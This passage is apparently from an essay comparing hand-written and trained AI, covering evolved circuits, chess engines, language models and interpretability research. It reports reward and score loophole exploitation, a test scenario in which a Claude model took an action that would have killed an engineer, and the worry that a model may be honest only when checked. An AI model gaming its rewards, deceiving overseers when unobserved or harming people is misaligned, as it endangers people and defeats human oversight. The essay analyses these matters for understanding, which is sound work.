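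Some other circuits scored well, but when Layzell connected an oscilloscope, he found that they did not oscillate steadily. They were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. They scored well because the radio signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds of the test. In other experiments, circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave them a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

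Layzell wanted circuits that generated their own signal, but his selection formula did not account for where the signal came from. He discovered the radios by using a second test that had played no part in the selection.

### Why selection mixes the parts together

Someone designing a circuit like Thompson's on paper would have to calculate how every piece of metal and silicon in it affects the others. Engineers can't do that, so they build circuits in layers, as programmers do with operating systems, and restrict how the parts interact. Thompson pointed out that these restrictions exist to make design manageable. A search that only measures the finished circuit doesn't need them, and his encoding didn't favour circuits with separate parts.

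Suppose a random change makes an idle cell delay its neighbour's signal slightly, and this raises the score, so the change survives. Every later change has to raise the score with that delay in place, so after a few hundred generations many other cells may depend on it. If an engineer then removes the idle cell, the circuit fails, even though the cell has no purpose on the wiring diagram. A human designer who noticed such a side effect early on would normally remove it, even if the circuit then performed worse, because it makes the rest of the design harder to work out.

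The same applies to how each part operates. In *Evolution in Materio*, Harding, Miller and Rietman describe an evolved oscillator that produced a saw-tooth wave on a chip meant for the square waves of digital logic. Its transistors were working outside their digital range, which the score did not penalize.

Selection can favour a simpler structure indirectly. Circuits that still work after random changes have more successful offspring, and those changes are less likely to break a circuit that relies on fewer cells. Thompson thought this might be why only 32 of his cells mattered. But the cells a circuit does rely on can still interact in ways that are hard to follow.

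### Hillis's sorting procedures

Hillis's evolved sorting program was ordinary software, so stray physical effects can't explain why he found it mysterious. In *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves* (1996), he describes starting with random sequences of instructions and keeping the 10 percent that came closest to putting words in alphabetical order. The survivors exchanged subroutines, and the process repeated for many generations. The result was more efficient than anything he could write, but he couldn't say how it worked. Twenty years later, in Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, he recalled that he could see every line of such programs and still couldn't explain why they sorted numbers.

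Hillis doesn't say how hard he tried to understand the program. Jurvetson's essay in MIT Technology Review implies that Hillis never took the time to reverse-engineer it, so the program may be less mysterious than it is reputed to be.

In a related experiment, described in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that each swap two numbers if they are in the wrong order. Between 1962 and 1969, people had reduced the comparisons needed to sort 16 numbers from 65 to 60. Hillis supplied the first 32 comparisons, which most of the best known networks share, and evolved the rest in a population of 65,536. His best network used 65 comparisons. He then evolved the test cases as well, in sets of 10 to 20, and paired each set with a network. A set's score was the number of its tests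 that the network failed, so the tests became harder as the networks improved. This produced a network with 61 comparisons, one more than the human record.

Anyone can verify such a network without understanding it. Sixteen different numbers can come in about 21 trillion orders, but it's enough to test the $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ lists of zeros and ones, because a network that fails on any list also fails on one of these. For example, if a network wrongly puts a 9 ahead of a 4, we can replace every number above 4 in the original list with 1 and the rest with 0. Each comparison still sends the larger value the same way, and swaps between equal values make no difference, so the network now puts a 1 ahead of a 0.

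So passing all 65,536 tests proves that a network is correct, whether a person or a search produced it. The proof is possible because "in the right order" is an exact specification and the network can only compare and swap.

### Limiting what the search may use

Thompson and Layzell later repeated the tone experiment with a 6 MHz clock that the circuit could use or ignore. They also scored each candidate under a range of operating conditions. According to Gordon and Bentley, the resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly. The circuit no longer depended on the physical quirks of one chip. But it still contained many brief stray signals, and Thompson thought it might be a design that people would not consider.

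Researchers at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory set a stricter limit by banning loops. Once the signals have settled, the output of a circuit without loops depends only on its current inputs, so the simulation and the hardware have to match. Miller's group evolved small adding circuits under a similar limit. By comparing adders for one-digit and two-digit binary numbers, they could see that both used a standard method, which adds each pair of digits and passes any carry to the next pair. Already knowing the method probably helped them recognize it.

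A circuit built from clean logic can still be wrong on inputs that nobody tested. Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-digit binary numbers, and scored it on only some of the possible inputs. The search never found a fully correct circuit, even when the program drew a new random selection of inputs in every generation. Such a circuit has only 64 possible inputs, so people can test them all. A circuit with 80 input wires has $2^{80}$ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 38 billion years. For circuits of that size, people need a proof, or a search that has to supply a proof, like the search Agarwal and colleagues used for their data stores.

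Bird and Layzell write that constraining evolution can make circuits more transparent but gives up the possible advantages of unconventional designs. Thompson believed that his circuit took up much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. Someone who has to verify a circuit will usually accept a larger one that is easier to understand.

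### From 32 cells to a general intelligence

Thompson and Layzell's failure to fully explain an evolved circuit of 32 cells is weak evidence of how opaque a grown program, such as an evolved AGI, would be. The part they couldn't explain was a property of the silicon, and routing signals out of the chip to measure them sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working. Software runs in almost the same way on any suitable computer, and researchers can record every number inside it without disturbing it.

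Hillis also offered the roundworm *C. elegans* as a comparison. People know how all of its few hundred nerve cells are connected, but they can't explain how its nervous system works. This parallel is closer but still inexact, because a map of the connections doesn't show how strongly each one acts, while researchers would know all the weights of an artificial network.

It is also harder to confine the search for an AGI to separate parts. Engineers can restrict a search for an adder to logic gates because they know that gates are enough. For an AGI, they would have to decide in advance which parts it needs and what may pass between them. Hillis believed that people could in principle engineer every piece of intelligence, but he estimated, without giving a calculation, that it would take 300 years. He pictured tens of thousands of people building separate boxes for vision, grammar and so on,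 and doubted that the brain divides up so neatly. If he was right, strict limits might keep a search from finding a general intelligence. Looser limits, such as requiring the result to work on many different machines, would avoid this problem but wouldn't make the result readable.

The problem with Layzell's score applies to software as well as circuits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across modern machine learning, including systems that exploited loopholes in their rewards. A collection of striking cases can't show how common such behaviour is.

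Hillis trusted his sorting program partly because it descended from hundreds of thousands of programs that had all done the job. Layzell's radios also descended from circuits that had scored well. A long ancestry is only as reassuring as the tests the ancestors passed, and nobody has a set of tests for general intelligence as complete as the 65,536 lists that test a sorting network.

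## Chess engines: the same task written, then learned

People have built strong chess programs both by writing rules and by training networks, and the Elo rating measures both kinds on one scale. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent.

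A chess engine has two main parts. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies. The evaluation function gives each position a score, such as +1 if White's advantage is worth about a pawn. The engine Stockfish is an unusually good test case because its developers replaced a hand-written evaluation function with a trained network but kept the hand-written search.

### Stockfish before 2020

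The search assumes that each player will choose their best move. Suppose the engine has calculated that moving its knight leaves it 0.3 pawns ahead against the best replies. It then examines a bishop move and finds a reply that leaves it a pawn behind. It can reject the bishop move without examining any other replies, because this one already makes the move worse than the knight move. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, saves an enormous amount of computation without changing the result.

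Stockfish also takes riskier shortcuts, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). For example, it checks what would happen if it passed instead of moving. If its position would still be good enough, it stops searching that line, on the assumption that a real move would be even better. This fails in positions where every legal move does harm, so the programmers added simple rules to detect such positions.

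The hand-written evaluation was a weighted sum, like the one in Stern's spam filter:

$$v(s)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

Here $\phi_i(s)$ measures some feature of the position $s$, and $w_i$ is that feature's weight. The features included the pieces each side has, where they stand, how freely they can move, the pawn structure and king safety. With made-up weights, an extra pawn adds 1.0, a pair of bishops adds 0.5 and an exposed king subtracts 0.7, for a total of 0.8. Many weights had one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the engine blended the two, a method the Chessprogramming wiki lists as "tapered eval". People chose the features, but they set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, so even this evaluation was partly grown.

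Developers tested their changes on Fishtest, a public system in which volunteers' computers play the changed engine against the current one. A useful change may be worth only two Elo points, which raises the expected score from 50 to 50.3 percent. Measuring a difference to within about two points can take 60,000 games. Fishtest resembles evolutionary search because developers kept the changes that won. But people proposed the changes for reasons they could state, whereas Thompson's circuits changed at random. A rule about king safety could have helped for a reason its author never thought of, so winning games didn't prove the stated reasons right.

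Supporters of plain-code AI say that Stockfish's Elo rating rose this way from 2748 in version 1.0 to 3528 in version 10, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. By the Elo formula, version 10 should score about 99 percent against version 1.0.

The developers' own figures support only part of this. According to Stockfish, version 14 was at least 400 points stronger than version 7, a top engine in 2016. But Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that version 12, which introduced the trained network, gained about 130 points over version 11. If the total was close to 400, the written versions from 7 to 11 gained at most about 270. The rest of the claimed 780 points depends on rating lists. Faster computers needn't explain it, since a list can correct for them. The CCRL testers, for instance, adjust thinking times to one reference processor, according to Banks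 (2026) in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. But the comparison is fair only if both versions also ran on the same number of processors.

The claim is plausible and suggests that the developers improved the engine mainly by replacing rules and adjusting numbers. A person reading ten lines a minute could finish all 14,000 lines of this superhuman program in three working days.

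### AlphaZero and the disputed match

In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules, a way to represent the board and moves, a network design and a search method, but no opening theory and no values for the pieces. For a position $s$, the network produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search gives most attention to moves that the network rates highly and that the search hasn't explored much yet. After each game, training changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce

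$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the prediction with the actual result $z$. If the network predicted 0.2 and the game was lost, the error is $(-1-0.2)^2=1.44$. The second term moves the network's probabilities towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the move probabilities from the search, so the network gradually learns to guess what a search would find. The last term keeps the weights small.

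Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many. AlphaZero discovered the 12 most popular human openings by itself.

AlphaZero played Stockfish in a 100-game match, with a minute per move. It won 28 games and drew the rest, a lead of 100 Elo points. Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000, because AlphaZero's network took much longer to evaluate each position. But the network also let AlphaZero concentrate on promising moves.

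Critics disputed the match conditions. Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for its table of positions it had already searched. That holds only about 100 million positions at ten bytes each, but Stockfish could search 4.2 billion in a minute, so it would often have lost earlier results. The fixed minute per move also prevented it from saving time for difficult positions. AlphaZero ran on four specialised chips, and there is no agreed way to compare these with the ordinary processors that Stockfish used. DeepMind later published the results of a longer match under more usual conditions, which AlphaZero also won.

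Independent matches were much closer. Stockfish still used its hand-written evaluation in the spring and summer of 2020, when it played Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, in two championship finals. Stockfish won one 53.5–46.5, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, and lost the other 94–106, according to *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. These scores equal leads of about 24 Elo points for Stockfish and 21 for Leela. More than two years after AlphaZero, the best written evaluation could still compete with a trained one if it had a fast enough search.

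### A small network in the same engine

In August 2020 the developers added a small network called NNUE to Stockfish. They had borrowed the idea from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only a few of its inputs. The first layer adds up a list of numbers $W_i$ for each active input $i$. If a move switches input $a$ off and input $b$ on, the engine can update the old sum $h$ instead of starting again:

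$$h_{\text{new}} = h - W_a + W_b$$

The developers trained the network on millions of positions, each with an evaluation from a search of moderate depth. So the network learned to estimate the result of such a search without running one.

This change allowed a much cleaner comparison than the AlphaZero match, because both versions used the same kind of search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games in which the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a score of 63 percent, or a gain of 92.8 ± 2.1 Elo points. In another 40,000 games, with more time and more processor threads, the gain was 89.5. The new version searched only half as many positions per second, according to the chess journalist Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, but the network's better evaluations more than made up for the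 lost speed.

At first, the engine used both evaluations. A change made in the same month, described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, made the engine use the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material. In lopsided positions, it used the written evaluation, which was faster and good enough.

The developers then stopped improving the written evaluation, and removed it in mid-2023. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) reproduces a note in which they called it "probably the best of its class" but no longer important to the engine's strength. It made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, it was by then about 250 points weaker than the network. That figure exaggerates the advantage of training, because the developers had spent three years improving only the network.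 The gain of about 90 points in 2020 is a fairer measure, because people were still working on the written evaluation then.

Stockfish remains the strongest engine in most competitions. In early 2026 it beat a newer engine, Reckless, 59–41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Version 19 came out that September, and the Stockfish team (2026) measured it as up to 44 rating points stronger than version 18. On Banks's list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting position, Reckless and version 18 are almost level.

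People still write much of the engine. The Stockfish developers report that in version 18 they improved the search and gave the network extra inputs that show which pieces are under threat. In version 19 they added inputs for pairs of pawns and dropped some of the threat inputs as redundant. In 2023 they had written that their hopes of getting new inputs from the old evaluation had failed, but chess knowledge has since proved useful in choosing the network's inputs. The training examples now come from another grown system, a Leela network, which scored hundreds of billions of positions for version 19.

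### What people can still read

The hand-written evaluation let a user see how much of a score came from king safety and how much from an extra pawn. The network gives only the total, and its weights have no labels.

Even with the old engine, nobody could follow all the reasons for a move, because the choice depended on comparisons among the billions of positions covered in a minute's search. The change made Stockfish's evaluation of a single position unreadable too.

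People had never strictly verified the old evaluation, because nobody can specify exactly what makes a position good without working out the result of perfect play. Developers trusted it because it won games, and they trust the network for the same reason. Some of an engine's results can be proved, though. If an engine finds a forced checkmate in three moves, a simple program can verify it by checking every legal reply, whether people wrote the engine's evaluation or trained it.

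Researchers have also tried to recover chess knowledge from a trained network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts inside AlphaZero that might be new to people. They assumed that the network represents a concept as a direction in its internal numbers. AlphaZero's search provides a chosen line of play and several worse ones. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's internal numbers after $t$ moves of the chosen line and a worse line, the researchers looked for a direction $v$ that solves

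$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the chosen line. They minimised the sum of the absolute values in $v$, which favours directions that use few of the network's numbers. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

They tested the method on concepts people had already defined. Directions that detect particular pieces passed 99 percent of the checks on new positions, while directions for concepts taken from Stockfish passed about 76 percent.

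Most of the new directions were useless or already familiar. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped that version choose AlphaZero's moves in other such positions. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then compared the rest with 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's, and removed 27.1 percent of them because human games explained them too well, which left fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

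Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
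| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop, then retreats when a pawn chases the bishop away. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king, which in one line makes it worthwhile to give up the queen. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square. After studying the solutions for this concept, the grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. Another concept involved valuing space over material, and a grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an earlier puzzle rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one.

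All four players improved, but one of them solved only one more puzzle than before. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, nobody has turned them into rules a programmer could use. The players learned from examples, much as the weaker network had. Supporters of plain-code AI cite the study as a sign that people could recover a network's knowledge piece by piece, but someone would still have to write each piece down.

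### Letting a language model write the features

In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had a language model write the evaluation's features as code. Their method, LeaPR, combines these features in decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether White has more than two extra pawns, with a prediction at the end of each path. In the more successful version, the program finds the path with the most error, gives the language model some positions that reach it, and prompts it for features that would distinguish them. The program keeps the feature that splits the positions best and repeats this up to 1,000 times.

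Early features were simple. One added up the value of each side's pieces in six lines of code. A later one used 51 lines to measure how close pawns were to becoming queens. It counted a pawn that needed $k$ more steps as $1/(1+k)$, with extra weight if no enemy pawn could stop it. Some finished programs had up to 50,000 lines.

Poesia and Sampaio compared LeaPR with a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and used Stockfish's judgement as the right answer. Lower error means a better estimate of the chance that White wins:

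| Evaluation | Training positions | Error | Matches Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | none | – | 11.4% |
| Decision trees on the bare board | 200,000 | 0.248 | 14.5% |
| LeaPR with GPT-4o-mini | 200,000 | 0.156 | 17.2% |
| LeaPR with GPT-5-mini | 200,000 | 0.160 | 33.5% |
| Transformer | 50 million | 0.161 | 30.3% |
| Transformer, longer training | 500 million | – | 58.5% |

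LeaPR matched the smaller transformer run using 250 times fewer positions, though the language models had already learned a lot about chess from text. The transformer improved greatly with more data, while LeaPR gained almost nothing beyond 200,000 positions. LeaPR's features also can't build on one another the way a network's layers can.

The GPT-4o-mini version had the lowest error but chose much worse moves than the GPT-5-mini version. To choose a move, an engine must compare positions that differ by only one move, and an evaluation can be accurate on average but still compare such positions badly. People who check an evaluation by its average error may therefore miss a serious weakness.

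Each LeaPR feature comes with a description that a reader can compare with the code. The final prediction is harder to follow because it averages 500 trees, each up to 50 comparisons deep, so a single position could involve 25,000 comparisons. The descriptions can still help a reader find mistakes. In a separate experiment on pictures of birds, LeaPR misclassified a land bird photographed against water, and two of the three most influential features measured vegetation.

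These results are for small language models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how good an evaluation today's coding agents could write.

### Why both methods work so well in chess

Hand-written engines surpassed the best human players without a trained network, so people can write a superhuman program for at least one demanding task. An engine with a trained evaluation later overtook them, as Sutton's account of AI would predict, but it still uses a hand-written search. Programmers can write the search because the rules of chess are exact. A short program can list every legal move and work out each resulting position without error, however many moves ahead it looks. The search can also make up for a poor evaluation, because a mistake in judging a position often becomes obvious a few moves later.

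A network can play well without this search. Poesia and Sampaio describe a transformer that reached grandmaster level against people online by predicting the value of each move directly. But it learned from 15 billion examples that Stockfish had scored, so Stockfish had already done much of the searching.

The exact rules help training just as much. A computer can play millions of games and score every one without human help, which made both Fishtest and AlphaZero possible. Programmers could also draw on centuries of expert advice about chess, but such knowledge isn't always enough. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found successful hand-written rules for judging positions in Go, another board game with exact rules.

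A general intelligence would have to plan in situations where nobody can list the possible actions or say exactly what each would lead to. Before a difficult conversation, a person may think through several ways to begin, but no program can calculate the other person's replies the way it calculates the position after a bishop move. Engineers could train a network to predict the replies, but its errors would tend to build up as the search went further ahead. Conversations also have no agreed final score, so engineers couldn't improve the program by having it practice 60,000 of them overnight.

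## Large language models: what people write, what training adds and what can be read back

A conversation has no final score as a chess game does, but developers of language models found another score that a machine can calculate. They take text that somebody has already written and measure how well a network predicts each next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The network gives every possible token a probability. If the token that actually came next had probability $p$, the error is

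$$-\log p$$

A network that gives the right token a probability of 10 percent has an error of 2.3. Training that raises the probability to 50 percent cuts the error to 0.69. Nobody has to mark the answers by hand, so developers can use nearly all the text they can collect.

A network trained this way also picks up abilities that nobody trained it for directly. Trott imagines engineers adjusting a machine of cogs and levers until it gives off the right patterns of exhaust fumes, then finding to their surprise that it can drive. The engineers know how they adjusted the machine, but not which cogs steer it.

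### What people write and what they don't

People write the network's architecture, the training program and the objective. Gyges describes the architecture as a fairly simple stack of matrices (tables of numbers), and says anyone who remembers calculus can follow the training. People also collect the training text, and later add examples of a chatbot answering questions correctly and not swearing at users. They write a harness around the finished network, with growing help from coding agents.

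The weights come from training. GPT-OSS-20b, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, has about 20 billion of them. Someone who read one weight per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need

$$\frac{20{,}000{,}000{,}000}{3{,}600 \times 8 \times 250} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ years}$$

That is about 11 times as long as a full-time reader would need to read Cyc's assertions at one a minute. Unlike an assertion in Cyc, a single weight also means almost nothing without the others. GPT-OSS-20b is a small model, and the largest have trillions of weights.

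By the definition used for spam filters, people write most of the kinds of parts in a deployed language model, but almost all of the numbers that determine its answers are grown. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that when a model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another.

### From "grown" to "nobody can set what it wants"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw an alarming conclusion from this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and its online *Resources for Chapter 2* contrast AI with traditional handcrafted software.

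In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another of the book's online pages, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers write readable code that adjusts numbers called weights, and that the AI is the weights. AI experts know a great deal about the code because they experiment with it constantly, but they may go for months without looking at a single weight. When an expert insists that people do understand AI, they are usually thinking of the code.

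When engineers want a model to do something new, they adjust the weights until it mostly does, without choosing how the model does it. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that engineers have much less power to shape the model's behaviour than they would have over a machine they understood.

Yudkowsky and Soares then apply this to motives. Evolution selected our ancestors for how many descendants they left, but most people want only a couple of children, if any, and care about many other things. Similarly, they expect training to produce a mixture of drives that gave good results during training, and *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* describes the result as an AI whose motives have little in common with ours. In *Why AI won’t do what we want by default*, Todd says developers can't write honesty into a model. They can only notice when it appears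 to act honestly and adjust it. He describes a test scenario in which, in 65 percent of cases, a Claude model took an action that would have killed an engineer, despite a lot of training against harming people. Researchers still dispute why the model did this.

The early steps are hard to deny. Layzell's evolved "oscillators" scored well by picking up radio signals, because his score measured the output and not its source. For the same reason, a model that is honest only when someone seems likely to check can get the same score as one that is always honest.

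It is less certain that poor understanding leads to poor control. For thousands of years, people who knew nothing about genes bred dogs by choosing which ones had puppies, and the dogs became gentle enough for families to leave with children. But breeders could watch a dog for years in the kind of home where its puppies would live, and no dog could work out that it was being tested. Developers want an AGI to do things that nobody has tried before, so their tests cover much less of what it will do. They can influence a model's goals but can't set them directly, and they have to find out by experiment how well they can set them indirectly.

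Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers few such experiments and relies on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with long parables and analogies.

### Two meanings of "understand"

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that people do understand these systems. They say we know a neural network's mechanism because we designed and built it, and we also know what it is for and which function we want it to approximate. They argue that unpredictable behavior doesn't rule out understanding, since experts understand pendulums and databases, which can also behave in ways nobody can predict. They think talk of mysterious AI mostly helps to sell it.

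A computer scientist who blogs as kripken wrote a long reply that quotes a question from their paper: if we understand how one unit of a network works, what changes when there are thousands? The unit they mean does the same calculation as the single unit in Stern's spam network.

A small example shows what changes. Suppose we want a unit to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It answers yes if $b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is above zero, so we need

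$$b \le 0, \qquad b+w_1>0, \qquad b+w_2>0, \qquad b+w_1+w_2\le 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $2b+w_1+w_2>0$, but adding the two outer ones gives $2b+w_1+w_2\le 0$. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. Three units together can compute the function. The first outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, the second outputs 1 if both are, and the third outputs 1 if the first does and the second doesn't. A person could know everything about a single unit without knowing that three can be combined this way. Someone given the nine numbers inside the three units would still have to work out that the units compute "one but not both".

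Kripken uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of understanding. The top level is what a system is for, the bottom level is what it consists of, and the middle level is the algorithm, the method by which the parts achieve the purpose. Suppose you have to beat a chess program. Knowing that its purpose is to play chess and having the computer in front of you won't help much, but if you find out that its algorithm looks only three moves ahead, you can set a trap that takes four.

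Guest and colleagues are right that people know the top and bottom levels of a language model, but the scientists they criticize mean that nobody knows most of the middle. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the same point with a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics covers every atom in it, but anyone who asks how it works wants to know about the gears. Even Cybernetic Forests' *The Black Box Myth*, which accuses the AI industry of exploiting the mystery, grants that the precise mechanism is unknown.

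People still disagree about whether the algorithm matters. In the passages that kripken quotes, Guest and colleagues compare networks to databases and say that what we don't understand is the data inside them. Kripken answers that a language model is far smaller than the text it learned from, so it has to compress the text, and a method of compression is an algorithm. In an example he borrows from the writer Ted Chiang, the best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program.

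I find kripken's side more convincing on checking. A list of a million memorized sums and a calculator get the same score on that file, but the list is useless for any sum that isn't on it. To know what a system will do with new inputs, people have to know which kind it is.

A commenter in the discussion *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* proposes a useful test, which is whether people can readily answer "Why did it do that?" They usually can for aeroplanes, bridges and the Linux kernel, but usually can't for plant varieties, most medicines and trained networks. No single programmer knows all of Linux, but for any particular behaviour someone can find the lines responsible and read what they are for.

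Yudkowsky and Soares make an even stronger claim about Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov. They say its engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in it. Hand-written programs don't always meet that standard. Stockfish's developers knew that one of its old weights represented the value of a pair of bishops, but if automatic tuning had set that weight, they couldn't have said why it wasn't slightly lower.

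### Reading one mechanism at a time

Mechanistic interpretability studies that middle level. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares it to a natural science, because researchers have to use experiments to discover how the networks work.

Researchers have worked out in detail some of the algorithms that language models learn. Models learn to add because their training text contains sums like 73 + 37 = 110, and there are too many possible sums to memorize. Gyges summarizes research which suggests that a model represents numbers as positions on a circle or a spiral, and adds them by making one rotation after another. For example, a dial with ten positions could give the last digit. Turning it 3 places from 0 for 73 and 7 more for 37 brings it back to 0. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the calculation through one of the company's models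 and found that most of it happens when the model reaches the equals sign. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one. Its explanation doesn't show how it added the numbers, because it learned to add and to explain addition from different examples.

Trott describes another mechanism, the induction circuit, which several language models contain. It checks whether the current token has appeared before and, if so, predicts whatever followed it last time. This may partly answer a puzzle that kripken raises. He gave a model a scene in which a soldier shouts at a large man called Crevyzik, a name that surely never occurred in its training text, and the model used the name correctly in its summary. Copying what followed "Crevy" last time would produce the right spelling, but it wouldn't explain how the model identified who was shouting at whom.

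Other researchers look for concepts instead of algorithms. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break the numbers inside a model into a large set of switches, only a few of which are on at any time. Anthropic's researchers found a switch that came on when Claude was discussing the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced it to stay on, Claude brought up the bridge even when it was irrelevant.

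Yudkowsky and Soares were particularly impressed by a demonstration from the research lab Transluce. At the time, language models often answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had another AI summarize the results in English. When the model got the question wrong, some of the most active positions were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed those positions, the model answered correctly.

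Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that anyone could have fixed the same fault in a five-line program without months of research. The demonstration also doesn't show that the repair is a good one, since suppressing the model's sense of dates might well make it worse at answering questions about dates.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda runs, got more discouraging results when it compared methods for detecting harmful requests. The simplest method, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and flags the request if the total is high. It did better than more sophisticated methods, and the team lost much of its enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. A probe takes so little computation that it can run on every request, but it shows only that some pattern in the numbers goes along with harmful requests, not what the model does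 with that pattern.

In the same year, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the networks themselves easier to read. They trained small language models with nearly all the weights held at zero, so each unit had only a few connections. They could then pick out the few connections that did a simple job, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching mark. These networks need much more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, so developers have a strong reason not to build their best models this way.

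Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to what AI safety requires. The hundredfold range suggests how little anyone knows about the work that remains.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

The most ambitious recent result concerns how models store structure. Each layer of a language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. If the vector for a sentence were just the sum of vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same, and the model couldn't tell who was chasing whom. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the idea that models solve this problem by attaching each word to a role, such as subject or object. Their equation for the vector $E$ is

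$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for a word and $r_i$ is a vector for its role. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. $W$ stretches and rotates the result, and $b$ shifts it. In the simplest case, the letters A and C have the codes 1 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Then CA becomes $3\times(1,0)+1\times(0,1)=(3,1)$, and AC becomes $(1,3)$.

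The researchers began with small networks that reverse lists of letters. They adjusted the numbers in the equation until its vectors came as close as possible to the network's own, then fed those vectors into the second half of the network, which produces the answer. When the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends of the list, each of ten copies of the network gave the right answer at least 99.98 percent of the time. When every letter had the same role, the method did very badly. The equation therefore can't imitate just anything, so its success is evidence about how the network works.

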